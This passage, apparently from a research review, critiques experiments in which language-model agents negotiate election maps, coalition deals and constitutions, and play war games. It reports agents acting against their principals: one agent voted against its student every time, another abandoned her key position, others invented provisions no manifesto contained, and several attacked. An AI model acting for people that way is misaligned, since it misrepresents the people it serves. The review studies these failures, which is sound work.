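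Some of the numbers also look wrong. Joe Biden won Michigan by almost three points in 2020, yet every Michigan map in the table leans Republican. Michigan's figures also nearly match North Carolina's, and Georgia's nearly match Pennsylvania's, which suggests an error in the data or the calculation. The experiment still demonstrates that LLM agents can carry out the procedure, but it isn't good evidence that the resulting maps are fairer.

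### The procedure or the model

Li and colleagues' other main claim is that their results are stable, varying 100 to 1,000 times less between runs than those of the usual methods. In Arizona the standard deviation of bias (the typical distance of a result from the average) was about 120 times smaller than with random maps, though for unfairness it was only about 25 times smaller. But random generators are meant to produce many different maps, so their users want a wide spread. The agents had a large set of options and always picked the one that suited their party, and the researchers ran them at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

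The researchers credit the procedure for this stability, and the language model does not seem to be its source. Results varied just as little when they replaced the agents with fixed rules, such as "always take the map with the greatest advantage for your party". Arizona's unfairness score stayed between 40.3 and 41.0 percent across nine language models. Cutting the number of maps on offer from 50 to 10 raised the score from 40 to 50 percent, while the choice of starting party hardly mattered.

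The spread may also be larger than reported. Li and colleagues repeated the Pennsylvania game to check that ten runs were enough. The average bias over ten runs was 0.79 points in the main experiment and 0.51 in the check. That gap is about 500 times the standard deviation they report, so something evidently differed between the two batches that the standard deviation does not capture.

The only evidence for the LLM is that its maps had lower unfairness scores than those of any fixed rule, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of strategic skill. But the agents' instructions were to win for their party, and a skilled partisan should win more seats against a weaker opponent. The researchers pitted stronger models against weaker ones but give only unfairness scores for these games. A pairing of two cheap models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, had the lowest score in four of the five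 states, which would be strange if low unfairness were a sign of skill.

Coast and Inland would find it harder to agree to use Choose-and-Freeze than to draw a map with it. The procedure works because both sides have already accepted it and neither can leave, but Inland has the same reason to refuse a fair procedure as to refuse proportional representation. An experiment could let the agents bargain over whether to use Choose-and-Freeze, with the old map staying in place if either side refused.

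### Coalition talks with a real outcome

Researchers can check simulated coalition talks against an agreement that real parties signed. The first attempt was *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*. Its dataset, POLCA, covers six two-party governments formed between 2011 and 2013, including Ireland's coalition of Fine Gael and Labour. Two agents negotiate over each sentence of a party's manifesto, and the outcome is used to predict whether the coalition agreement includes that sentence fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4, rather than human coders, judged what the real agreements had included.

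The researchers also tested the same model, GPT-3.5, without negotiation, by giving it a sentence and asking whether the agreement would include it. On a measure that weights the three possible answers equally, the negotiating agents averaged 46.5 out of 100 across the twelve parties, and direct questioning averaged 45.7. Random guessing would score 33 at best. Direct questioning did better for five of the twelve parties, even though the negotiating agents received feedback on how well their results matched the real agreement. The simulated bargaining added almost nothing to the prediction. GPT-3.5 was a weak negotiator by today's standards, so a newer model might do better, but the comparison shows why such studies need a version without negotiation.

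*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated a harder case with a newer model. After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a government. They held 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats, so the coalition would have lost its majority if any party had left.

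In the simulated talks, three party agents negotiate through a formateur, the Belgian term for the politician who leads the formation of a government. The researchers trained the party agents on the manifestos to keep them to their party's line. On every topic, each party agent first retrieves up to five relevant passages from its manifesto and states its aims and red lines. The formateur then drafts a compromise and revises it over four rounds into a final text. The researchers chose four rounds because more added little in early trials. They ran the talks on 22 policy topics, from education to animal welfare, and repeated the whole simulation three times.

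A second model then compared the results with the real coalition agreement, provision by provision. Of 2,629 provisions across the three simulations, 9.9 percent were in the real agreement, 35.9 percent were partly in it, and the rest were absent. These figures measure how much of the simulated text matched the real agreement. The share of the real agreement that the simulations anticipated could be far lower.

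"Partly" is also a generous category, because most of these provisions contained the right commitment but added a number or an institution that the real agreement lacks. Invented details were common throughout, such as a target of spending 1.15 percent of national income on education, which no manifesto contained. Education had the highest share of provisions wholly or partly present, at 75 percent. Finance and budget had the lowest, at 28 percent, with only about 1 percent fully present. This is a serious weakness for bargaining research, since budgets are where one party's gain is most clearly another's loss.

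Van Mulders and colleagues also traced each provision to its origin. About 29 percent had no source in any manifesto, and 72 percent of those were absent from the real agreement, compared with 49 percent of provisions that came from a manifesto and were preserved or only diluted in the talks. This difference would probably appear without any negotiation, because the real parties started from the same manifestos. A program that copied out manifesto promises might score about as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison. One hint that the talks contributed something is that 59 percent of provisions merging different parties' demands were at least partly in the real agreement, compared with 53 percent of those that survived unchanged from one manifesto.

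The training data for Gemma 3, the model behind the agents, may also have included the Flemish agreement, which had been public for years when Google released the model. The researchers also took their list of topics from the agreement. A test on talks that finished after the model's training would rule out the possibility that it had been trained on the outcome.

Van Mulders and colleagues scored each party by giving it three points for every manifesto provision that survived intact, two for a diluted one and one for a share in a merged one. N-VA came first in all three simulations, averaging 40 percent of the points to CD&V's 32 and Open Vld's 28, the same order as their seat counts. But the formateur was N-VA's own trained model, instructed to act as a neutral broker, and its prompt included figures for each party's voting power. An untrained formateur given the same figures favoured the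 moderate parties. The ranking thus depends heavily on who acts as formateur, which may well be true of real coalition talks too.

No party agent could leave the talks in the simulation. In the real parliament, any of the three parties could have ended the coalition's majority by leaving, and that threat gives even the smallest partner some power. The simulation replaces the threat with a number in the formateur's prompt.

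### Votes, vetoes and the price of no deal

Researchers can give each side in a game a real veto and observe how it affects the deals. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play the representatives of three groups and told each representative to earn its group as much as possible. One of them asked for a certain kind of plan, another (the proposer) picked the only offer, and then all three voted. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

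In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each with two versions of the messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. A constitution adopted by majority vote could similarly hurt a minority faction, while one that needs everyone's consent may never pass.

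The second study, with the Chinese model Qwen3-Next-80B, shows why so many offers fail under unanimity. In each of 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would leave everybody better off, and two of the four available plans would have done so. The proposer could see all the payoffs, and its prompt included a reminder that it needed three yes votes. It still offered one of those two plans in only 6 games, when picking at random would have produced about 30. A second copy of the proposer, which also saw how many groups gained under each plan, offered one in 31 games, about the level of chance.

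The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the losing group vetoed all 83 others. The deadlocks therefore came from a proposer that kept making offers another representative was bound to refuse.

Neither of Fearon's explanations fits these failures. Private information did not cause them, because the proposer knew the payoffs, and nobody had to trust a promise, because an approved plan took effect automatically. If failure to agree in Ali's game had meant civil war, a researcher who looked only at the outcomes could easily have blamed distrust between the groups. An agent that cannot find an obvious deal will cause wars that bargaining theory doesn't predict. A game about election rules should therefore include some rounds with an obvious deal, to check whether the agents find it.

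The payoff when no proposal wins also matters. In *NomicLaw*, agents draft laws in response to one of four made-up dilemmas about AI, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Each agent has one vote and may vote for its own draft. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns the agents 5 points each. An agent that cared only about points would want a decisive vote only if it had at least an even chance of winning, which few agents in a group of ten can have. The safest plan is for everyone to vote for themselves and take the 5 points. Yet when ten different models played together, 90 of 120 rounds produced a winner. The agents were clearly not playing for points alone, so game designers cannot assume that agents will follow the payoffs written into the rules.

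The study compares 24 runs of such mixed groups with 40 runs of groups made up of five copies of one model. Copies voted for themselves far more often. Llama 2 did so in 87 percent of rounds among copies, while no model exceeded 44 percent in the mixed groups. In 45 percent of cases, copies voted for an agent that had just supported them, compared with 16 percent in mixed groups. Agents in mixed groups changed their votes in 72 percent of rounds, compared with 43 percent among copies. *NomicLaw* presents this pattern as evidence that mixing models makes deliberation less insular.

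Group size explains part of the difference. An agent that votes at random picks itself one time in five in a group of five and one time in ten in a group of ten. Agents are also more likely to return each other's votes by chance in the smaller group. Group size fully explains the reported difference in how densely votes connect the agents, which is 0.25 among copies and 0.11 in mixed groups, with no variation. Each agent casts exactly one vote, so the density must be 1 divided by the number of other agents, which is 1/4 in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten. The gap in self-voting is too large for chance alone to explain, but a fair test would compare groups of equal size.

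Some models were also much more persuasive than others in the mixed groups. DeepSeek-R1's proposals won 21 of the 120 rounds and Llama 2's won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. If Coast and Inland used different models, the faction with the more persuasive model might get better election rules because of its model rather than its strength. A designer can control for this by having the models swap sides.

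### Rules that the players write themselves

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared constitutions that agents write for themselves with ones produced by a computer search. Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, in two teams of three, played one of three games. In the grid world, they gathered materials for building projects and could rob or attack each other. In the public goods game, they decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and in the trading game, they swapped resources. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent with the worst record.

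In the method called deliberation, the agents start with a blank constitution. Every ten turns each agent can propose up to two amendments, and a simple majority adopts or rejects them. The researchers switched off the debate phase, so the agents proposed and voted without discussion. In the other method, called evolution, a program writes a set of rules, tests them in simulated games, changes them and keeps the versions that score best. After 30 cycles the result becomes the fixed constitution. A third group of runs had no constitution.

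The public goods game best shows the difference. Each player receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and all players share it equally. With six players, each token contributed returns a quarter of a token to its contributor, so each player does better by contributing nothing, although all do better if everyone contributes. Other versions kept the pool the same size or shrank it by a quarter. The score in the table combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, and its practical maximum is about 0.6.

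| Game | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool grows by half | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool stays the same | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool shrinks by a quarter | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The study's 180 runs include a second set for the first public goods game, which gave nearly the same results. The search clearly did best in the grid world and the ordinary public goods game. The methods did not differ significantly in trading. When the pool shrank, the search's rules became the worst of the three because they still required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, which now destroyed wealth. The agents who wrote their own rules could see how the game had changed.

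The comparison somewhat favoured the search, which tried to maximise the same score that the researchers used to compare the methods. The agents had instructions to improve survival and productivity, but each also had to consider its own survival. Factions have the same conflict of interest when they write election rules, so in this respect the agents' constitutions are more relevant. But the two teams did not bargain as blocs, and each agent voted individually.

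Niranjani and colleagues emphasize punishment most. In the public goods game, a player can spend one token to take three from another. The search found a rule to punish anyone who contributes less than the maximum. The agents who wrote their own rules did not propose such a rule in any of 30 runs. The researchers think a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members, and that this explains much of the gap in performance.

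Their own data leave room for doubt. Players in the public goods game spent no tokens on punishment in any run, including those under the punishment rule. The threat may have been enough to deter free riders, but it is equally possible that the agents contributed 10 tokens because another rule told them to. A run with that rule but without the threat would show which explanation is right. The count of 30 also includes 10 trading runs, in which players could not punish anyone, and 10 grid-world runs, in which they could only attack or steal.

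In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents instead adopted penalties of some kind, which are more relevant to election rules. In one constitution, they wrote that the system would automatically correct any payment below the minimum, but the program contained nothing that could do so. These agents wrote rules for an outside enforcer that did not exist. Coast and Inland could make the same mistake if they signed a rule that "violations will be corrected" without deciding which of them would act and what that side would gain by acting.

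### The experiments side by side

| Study | Whom the agents act for | What they bargain over | How a run can end | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two American parties, described in prompts | District lines | A complete map | 10 per state in the main experiment, up to 500 in one check |
| *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* | Pairs of parties in six countries | Sentences from manifestos | Each sentence included, partly included or left out | Six coalitions, with a fixed random seed |
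| Van Mulders and colleagues | Three Flemish parties | A government programme on 22 topics | A final agreement | 3 |
| Ali | Three groups with set payoffs | One of several plans | The plan passes, or all get the fallback | 60 games with Qwen, 12 with GPT-4.1 |
| *NomicLaw* | Nobody | Laws about AI | A winning law or no decision in each round | 64 |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Themselves, in two teams | Their own rules of conduct | The game stops after 40 or 80 turns | 180, of which 60 had agents writing rules |

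## Whether an agent represents its faction faithfully

An agent representing a faction can misread what the faction wants, drift from the faction's position during the talks, or hold the position but bargain badly. Any of these failures can change how a game ends, and it is impossible to tell from the ending alone which of them occurred.

In the worked example, Coast keeps the peace only if it expects to win at least a third of later elections. Suppose Inland offers rules that would give Coast a quarter of them. Coast's real supporters would rather fight, but an agent that misreads them as wanting order above all signs, and the game records an agreement where the real factions would have gone to war. If Inland instead offers 40 percent, Coast's real supporters would accept. An agent that mistakes them for zealots refuses, which makes the simulated conflict look harsher than the real one.

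An agent that drifts starts with the right threshold and loses it. Ten rounds of courteous messages may lead it to accept the quarter it rejected in the first round, and ten rounds of insults may lead it to refuse the 40 percent it would once have welcomed. An agent can also keep the right threshold throughout and still never propose a deal that both sides would sign, like the proposers in Ali's game. Such a failure makes the conflict look harsher, but poor bargaining can also make it look milder, for instance if Coast's agent calls off the protests in return for a promise that nobody can enforce.

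A researcher can distinguish these failures by asking a copy of the agent, before and after the talks, which deals its faction would accept. Wrong answers before the talks indicate that the agent misread its faction, while answers that are right before and wrong after indicate that it drifted from the faction's position. If the answers are right both times and the result is still bad, the agent probably bargained badly.

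### Learning what a principal wants

The Stanford class tested how well agents can learn their principals' views. A week before the students trained their agents, they voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would be used to test the agents. In class, each student talked with Claude about how they would vote and why. Software saved the answers in a file and added it to the agent's prompt. The agents, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same ten proposals.

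In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the agents voted the same way as their students 62 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent expected from coin flips. Over a few hundred votes the difference is unlikely to be luck, but chance is a weak baseline. If most students favoured most of the proposals, an agent that always voted yes might have done as well without knowing anything about its student. The paper does not include that comparison.

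Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One student had noticed that Claude kept asking about topics she had already covered, so she demanded ten rapid questions that would be hard for her. The other answered only a few questions but told Claude to argue with his replies. The teacher considers both methods promising, but he picked them out after seeing the scores, and two successes among thirty students are too few to show that the methods work.

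A faction's views are harder to learn than a person's, because its members disagree. The class also found that many people have no settled view on many issues. An agent then has to work out what its principal would want, and it may substitute the model's own leanings. Most simulated factions are never interviewed. Their agents receive a short description instead, and a longer one doesn't always help.

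Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested how faithfully LLM agents represent 34 kinds of interested party, such as chipmakers. The researchers told each agent which party it represented and asked whether a proposed AI policy would benefit or harm that party. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 against judgments that another model had extracted from published expert analyses, giving benefits and harms equal weight. When they added a description of what each party does, wants and fears, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.61 to 0.45, though the descriptions helped some other models. Adding 16 past examples with the correct answers raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.72.

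All three models also scored higher as a neutral analyst judging every party at once (0.71 to 0.77) than as separate agents each playing one party (0.60 to 0.65). The analyst could compare the parties, which may explain the difference, so playing a role may not itself be harmful. Still, telling a model that it is Inland does not ensure that it understands Inland's interests. A designer could give each agent examples of deals that its faction has accepted and rejected, which would probably convey more than another paragraph about the faction's fears.

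### Drift towards agreement

Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which suits an assistant better than a partisan. *Simulating Ideological Deadlock* tries to measure how well agents keep to a partisan role despite that training. In 29 trials, agents running on Google's Gemini argued for 15 rounds over a historical dispute that allowed no compromise. Their instructions were to play radically opposed, uncompromising characters. The researchers first let them argue alone, then added a mediator whose job was to find a synthesis. The researchers scored each turn with LIWC-22, a program that counts words linked to psychological traits.

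The mediator had no clear effect on how complex the agents' reasoning was (p = 0.312) or how hostile they sounded (p = 0.300). But the agents largely dropped their dominant tone, a change of about 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that models settle simulated conflict "through submission rather than intellectual synthesis".

"Submission" is a strong word for this change in vocabulary, because an agent can write more modestly and still refuse every demand. None of the three measures records concessions. The mediator also arrived in the second phase, so the agents might have softened over time without it. The result is still a reason for caution when adding a peace envoy to a game, because if agents become meek whenever a neutral party joins, the envoy will look more effective than a real one would be.

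Van Mulders and colleagues tried to prevent drift by retraining the model for each party. They divided each party's manifesto into passages and used Gemma 3 to turn them into training examples. Each example has a question a citizen might ask, an answer in the party's voice, and a well-written answer to reject. The rejected answer either argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a side.

The first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to produce the partisan answers. It learns to write "we will" instead of "the party proposes". The researchers argue that this mostly changes the style, and that the model falls back into neutrality when an opponent presses it. They therefore added direct preference optimization, which trains the model on both answers. It tries to increase this quantity:

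0.1 × [ln(*c* / *c*₀) − ln(*r* / *r*₀)]

Here *c* and *r* are the model's current probabilities of giving the partisan and the rejected answer, and *c*₀ and *r*₀ are the same probabilities after the first stage. The quantity starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the partisan answer and halves that of the rejected one, the quantity rises to about 0.14. The first stage only made partisan answers more likely, whereas this stage also penalises neutral answers directly. The agents also look up manifesto passages during the talks, so they don't have to rely on the model's memory.

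In the final agreements, 44 percent of provisions kept a manifesto commitment intact, and another 14 percent kept a weakened version. These figures leave out every promise that disappeared during the talks, so they do not measure how faithful the agents were. They also cannot show that the training helped, because the researchers did not compare the trained agents with agents that only received instructions. They leave that comparison to future work.

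The training could even overcorrect, making an agent more stubborn than its party's real negotiators and a conflict look harsher than it is. Many of the training examples teach the model to avoid non-committal answers. The model also learns from manifestos, which parties write to win votes and which list what a party wants but seldom what it would settle for.

### Agents that split into camps or refuse to move

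Agents do not always come to agree with each other. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents opinions on a five-step scale from left to right. They ran separate simulations on party loyalty, gun control and an abortion ban, mainly with OpenAI's ChatGPT models. Each agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose whom to talk to and tried to persuade them, then updated its opinion based on the messages it received.

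The share of neutral agents fell from 40 percent at the start to 22.5 percent on party loyalty, 5.1 percent on abortion and 0.4 percent on gun control by the end. The other agents had formed a left-wing and a right-wing camp. Depending on the issue, between 48.5 and 88.3 percent of interactions took place within a camp.

The left-wing camp was larger. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed, so that neither had an opponent to persuade it. Some right-leaning agents still switched sides, but no left-leaning agents did. Agents also wrote things that contradicted their own opinions. For example, one neutral agent declared strong support for the Democrats.

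The researchers then told the agents to check whether what they wrote fitted their current opinion, and to rewrite it until it did. This reduced the inconsistency by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the issue. The agents still split into two camps, but these were now about the same size. The check is easy enough to add to any game. Without it, a faction whose views resemble the model's own has an advantage. If the model leans towards Coast, Inland's agent may give way first, and the game will end in peace on Coast's terms for reasons unrelated to either side's strength.

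The lean can also go the other way. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) found that discussing political statements often moved groups of 32 agents to the right. They used different models and questions, so designers should measure their own model's lean on their own issues before the first run.

In three simulation runs by Le and colleagues, 10 or 13 agents played governments and industries arguing over the 2022 American restrictions on chip exports. After ten rounds, none of the 36 agents had changed its stance. In one run, agents reported 13 changes of position, but 12 of these only repeated that the restrictions should expand.

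The researchers also had agents judge whether each of 20 AI policies would benefit or harm them, then exchange messages about the policies for 20 rounds. Agents that read only opposing answers and had to rebut them or concede changed 4 percent of their initial answers, compared with 15 percent when agents chose whom to lobby and 17 percent when everyone saw all the answers. Asking agents to debate may therefore make them less likely to change their answers than letting them talk.

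But an agent can keep its stance and still change what it does. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal, and replayed each from the same starting point. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8 percent of cases without the proposal and in 35.5 percent with the other agent's full argument. It did so in 40.5 percent when the prompt only named the action as an option, so the agents were responding to the suggestion rather than the reasons for it.

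Instructions had a similarly large effect on alliances. In one run about the chip restrictions, none of the 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese participants. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A researcher could easily mistake that for a diplomatic breakthrough. The list of moves in Coast's and Inland's briefings may have a similar effect, because it includes "attack", which the agents might never have considered otherwise. The effect could be smaller for violence, since the replays used only proposals that the agents had already accepted once.

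### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in who talks to whom, what the agents have to defend and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Agents | Contacts | Position at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulating Ideological Deadlock* | Opponents, later with a mediator | Fixed | Uncompromising characters | Less dominant tone after the mediator joined |
| Piao and colleagues | 1,000 | Chosen by the agents | An opinion, open to change | Two camps |
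| Le and colleagues, chip restrictions | 10 or 13 | Chosen by the agents | The interests of a government or industry | No change of stance |
| El and colleagues | 32 | Fixed friendly and unfriendly ties | A personal profile | Stronger opinions, with a pull towards consensus |

Piao and colleagues' agents split into camps largely because they could choose their partners. When the agents' own network was replaced with a random or static one, a single camp came to dominate. Coast's and Inland's agents are in a similar position, since neither can switch to a partner it agrees with more. But if each faction has several agents that confer privately between rounds, the game may recreate the conditions in which camps form.

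An agent with interests to protect also has more reason to hold its position than one with only an opinion. Le and colleagues' agents acted for parties that stood to gain or lose from a policy, and in the message tests every prompt began with the agent's identity. Piao and colleagues' agents did not represent anyone and were invited to reconsider in every round. A change of opinion like theirs is a failure of representation only when an agent has instructions to speak for somebody else.

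Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested how instructions affect five models from 2026. Two communities of agents began with very different opinions. With ordinary instructions, the gap between them shrank by about half or more. It did not shrink at all when the instructions gave the agents confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. None of the models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion without being told to. Piao and colleagues saw some agents become more extreme after meeting opponents, but several of those comparisons rest on fewer than 50 interactions.

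The choice of model mattered just as much. Yang had six agents hold a written discussion and measured how far apart their opinions were at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100. In groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents, opinions ended within about 5 points of each other, while in groups of DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen agents they ended between 59 and 76 points apart. Whether the same game ends in settlement or deadlock could therefore depend on which company's model the agents run on.

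A model's behavior with one opponent did not predict its behavior in a group. Yang also measured how far an agent's opinion moves when a single neighbor's stated opinion changes. For every 10-point change, DeepSeek moved 4.3 points, the most of the five models, and Claude moved 1.5, the least. Yet in group discussions DeepSeek resisted changing its opinion and Claude yielded. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that adding agents can also magnify or reverse a model's bias, or create a new one. A test for drift is therefore informative only if it uses the same model, number of agents and message format as the game itself.

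### Bargaining for real people

Researchers can ask real principals whether they like what their agents did, which is impossible when a principal exists only as a description. But none of the three studies with human participants discussed here tests hostile factions. The Stanford students were classmates, and in the other two studies the researchers randomly assigned people their interests or labels.

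A week after the voting test, each student's agent received 100 tokens and joined the mock legislature. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. One agent voted against its student's wishes every time and gave no clear reason. It had not sold those votes, because no other agent would make a deal with it. A second agent abandoned its student's position on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly.

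Other agents stuck to their positions but bargained badly. Many spent tokens on bribing agents that already intended to vote their way. One agent did better by selling its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spending the tokens on the other two. The student thought a good legislator would have done the same, though the teacher warns that it may have been a fluke. A researcher who counted only votes would have scored the sale as a betrayal. To judge such trades, an agent needs to know how much each issue matters to its principal, and few students had taught their agents this. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to use them carefully.

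In an earlier experiment by the same teacher, agents with conflicting goals had to share a pool of tokens too small for all of them. Over twelve sessions, their constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and they spent nearly all their debates on procedure. In a game about election rules, such a run could count as deadlock even if there was a deal both factions would have accepted.

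*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) removed the problem of misreading by assigning people their goals. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and they earned a bonus for increasing the value of their holdings. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

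Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach. The rest wanted no help. Yet the groups gained most with access to the delegate. Groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6.

The evidence for the delegate is weaker than it first appears. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, although the recruitment, pay and rules were the same. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond. This left players less time to consider suggestions from the adviser or coach, whereas the delegate could act on its own.

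The researchers think this happens because people filter out good suggestions. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created a joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people proposed alone. Players often changed or ignored the advice and returned to cautious trades that seemed fair to them, such as one chip for one chip.

Such caution reduces the bonus in a game about chips, but in politics it may be part of what the principal wants. Coast's supporters might reject a profitable deal because it rewards Inland for years of unfair maps. An agent that accepted the deal would trade better than its principals but represent them less faithfully, and the simulated conflict would look milder than the real one. A researcher would have to ask people from the faction whether they would accept such a deal before treating it as peace.

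### The penalty for using an agent

Even an agent that understands its principal, stays loyal and bargains well may get a worse deal because people know it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people from 776 groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Every player was in fact human, and players did not know how they were labelled to others, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

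In groups with both labels, players who appeared to be AI earned an average of 73 pence per round, while those who appeared to be human earned 88 pence, a gap of about 18 percent. The "AI" players were included in the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the "human" players. Being left out of deals explained only 29 percent of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed. The gap already appeared in the first offers, when players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

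Telling some groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of people made little difference to the gap, though a modest effect is still possible. The gap was 15 pence in those groups and 16 pence in groups told that the AI agents were independent.

If Coast sent an AI agent to negotiate with human politicians from Inland, the agent might therefore get worse terms than a human negotiator would. A simulation with agents on both sides leaves out this penalty. Groups in which every player carried the AI label earned an average of 77 pence, close to the 81 pence in all-human groups. The label reduced people's earnings most when they bargained against someone who appeared to be human.

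## Experiments in which agents can go to war

In the bargaining experiments described so far, the worst result was a bad deal or no deal. A few other experiments let agents attack or sabotage each other, and the agents often do. None of these experiments includes bargaining over election rules, so each covers only part of how failed talks between Coast and Inland could lead to civil war.

### Two gunslingers, 320 games

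Chupilkin's game closely matches Fearon's story of the two gunslingers. An agent's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, a fight in which both attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst. The prompt gives this ranking in words, without numbers. In any single period, an agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Peace can be the better choice only if the game continues and the agent gives some weight to later periods.

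The game has four versions, and each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The basic version has two agents, no messages and an unknown number of periods. The other three each change only one feature of it. One adds a third agent, one opens a public message log, and one tells the agents that the game lasts exactly ten periods. The table gives the share of games that ended in war.

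| Model | Basic version | Third agent | Public messages | Known last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

Each cell has 20 games, so one game shifts a rate by five percentage points, and GPT-5's small drop with messages could easily be chance. The gap between Sonnet and the other models is far too large to be chance.

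Some of this gap may come from the models interpreting the rules differently. The basic prompt doesn't say whether an agent collects a payoff every period or only when the game ends. If only the final outcome counts, waiting has no value and an immediate attack makes sense, but a long peace may be worth more than one successful attack if payoffs add up. Sonnet wrote about "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would guarantee it avoided the worst payoff.

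Knowing which period was last led agents to attack early, as reasoning backwards from that period predicts for these payoffs. Of the 80 wars in this version, 60 began in the first period, and some agents wrote out the whole backward argument before attacking. The other 20 began later, which strict backward reasoning rules out, but only one began in the last period. An announced end date should be less dangerous for Coast and Inland, because war would hurt whoever started it, whereas Chupilkin's agents always gain by attacking in the final period.

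War is more common with three agents partly because there is one more agent that could start it. If two agents each attacked half the time, independently of each other, 75 percent of games would end in war, which matches GPT-5 Mini's rate in the basic version. With three such agents, the rate would be 87.5 percent without any of them becoming more aggressive. The same calculation for all four models gives an average war rate of about 71 percent, compared with 65 percent in the basic version and 81 percent in the actual three-agent games. The extra agent alone could therefore account for roughly a third of the increase. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which had no wars in the basic version. All three agents attacked at once in 33 of the 65 three-agent games that ended in war.

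### Peace before the first message

According to bargaining theory, messages should help players who only need to coordinate. This game roughly fits that description, because no player has hidden strengths and lasting peace can benefit both sides. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting agents signal and reciprocate.

The entire difference of 18 wars between the two versions arose before either agent could read a message. The agents choose simultaneously, and a message reaches the other agent only in the following period. In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 in the basic version. Knowing that a channel existed, or having to write something for the other side to read, apparently made the agents less likely to attack. After the first period, there were few wars left for messages to prevent. One of the 47 surviving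 games with messages later ended in war, as did one of the 29 without.

Agents also used their messages to try to make rules. For example, one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead. This rule isn't self-enforcing, because an agent that has decided to attack gains by keeping quiet. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and Gemini about shared long-term gains. GPT-5 openly argued for attacking in almost half of its public messages.

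Chupilkin treats the players in this game as stand-ins for states, but they are nameless agents with nothing to bargain over. Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first, which drives this game, is seldom large enough to cause a war by itself. The game leaves out the commitment problem most relevant to election rules, in which conceding today leaves a side weaker tomorrow. The attacker also never faces a counterattack, while a faction that fired on the other's supporters might face years of fighting.

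### Threats and use in nuclear crises

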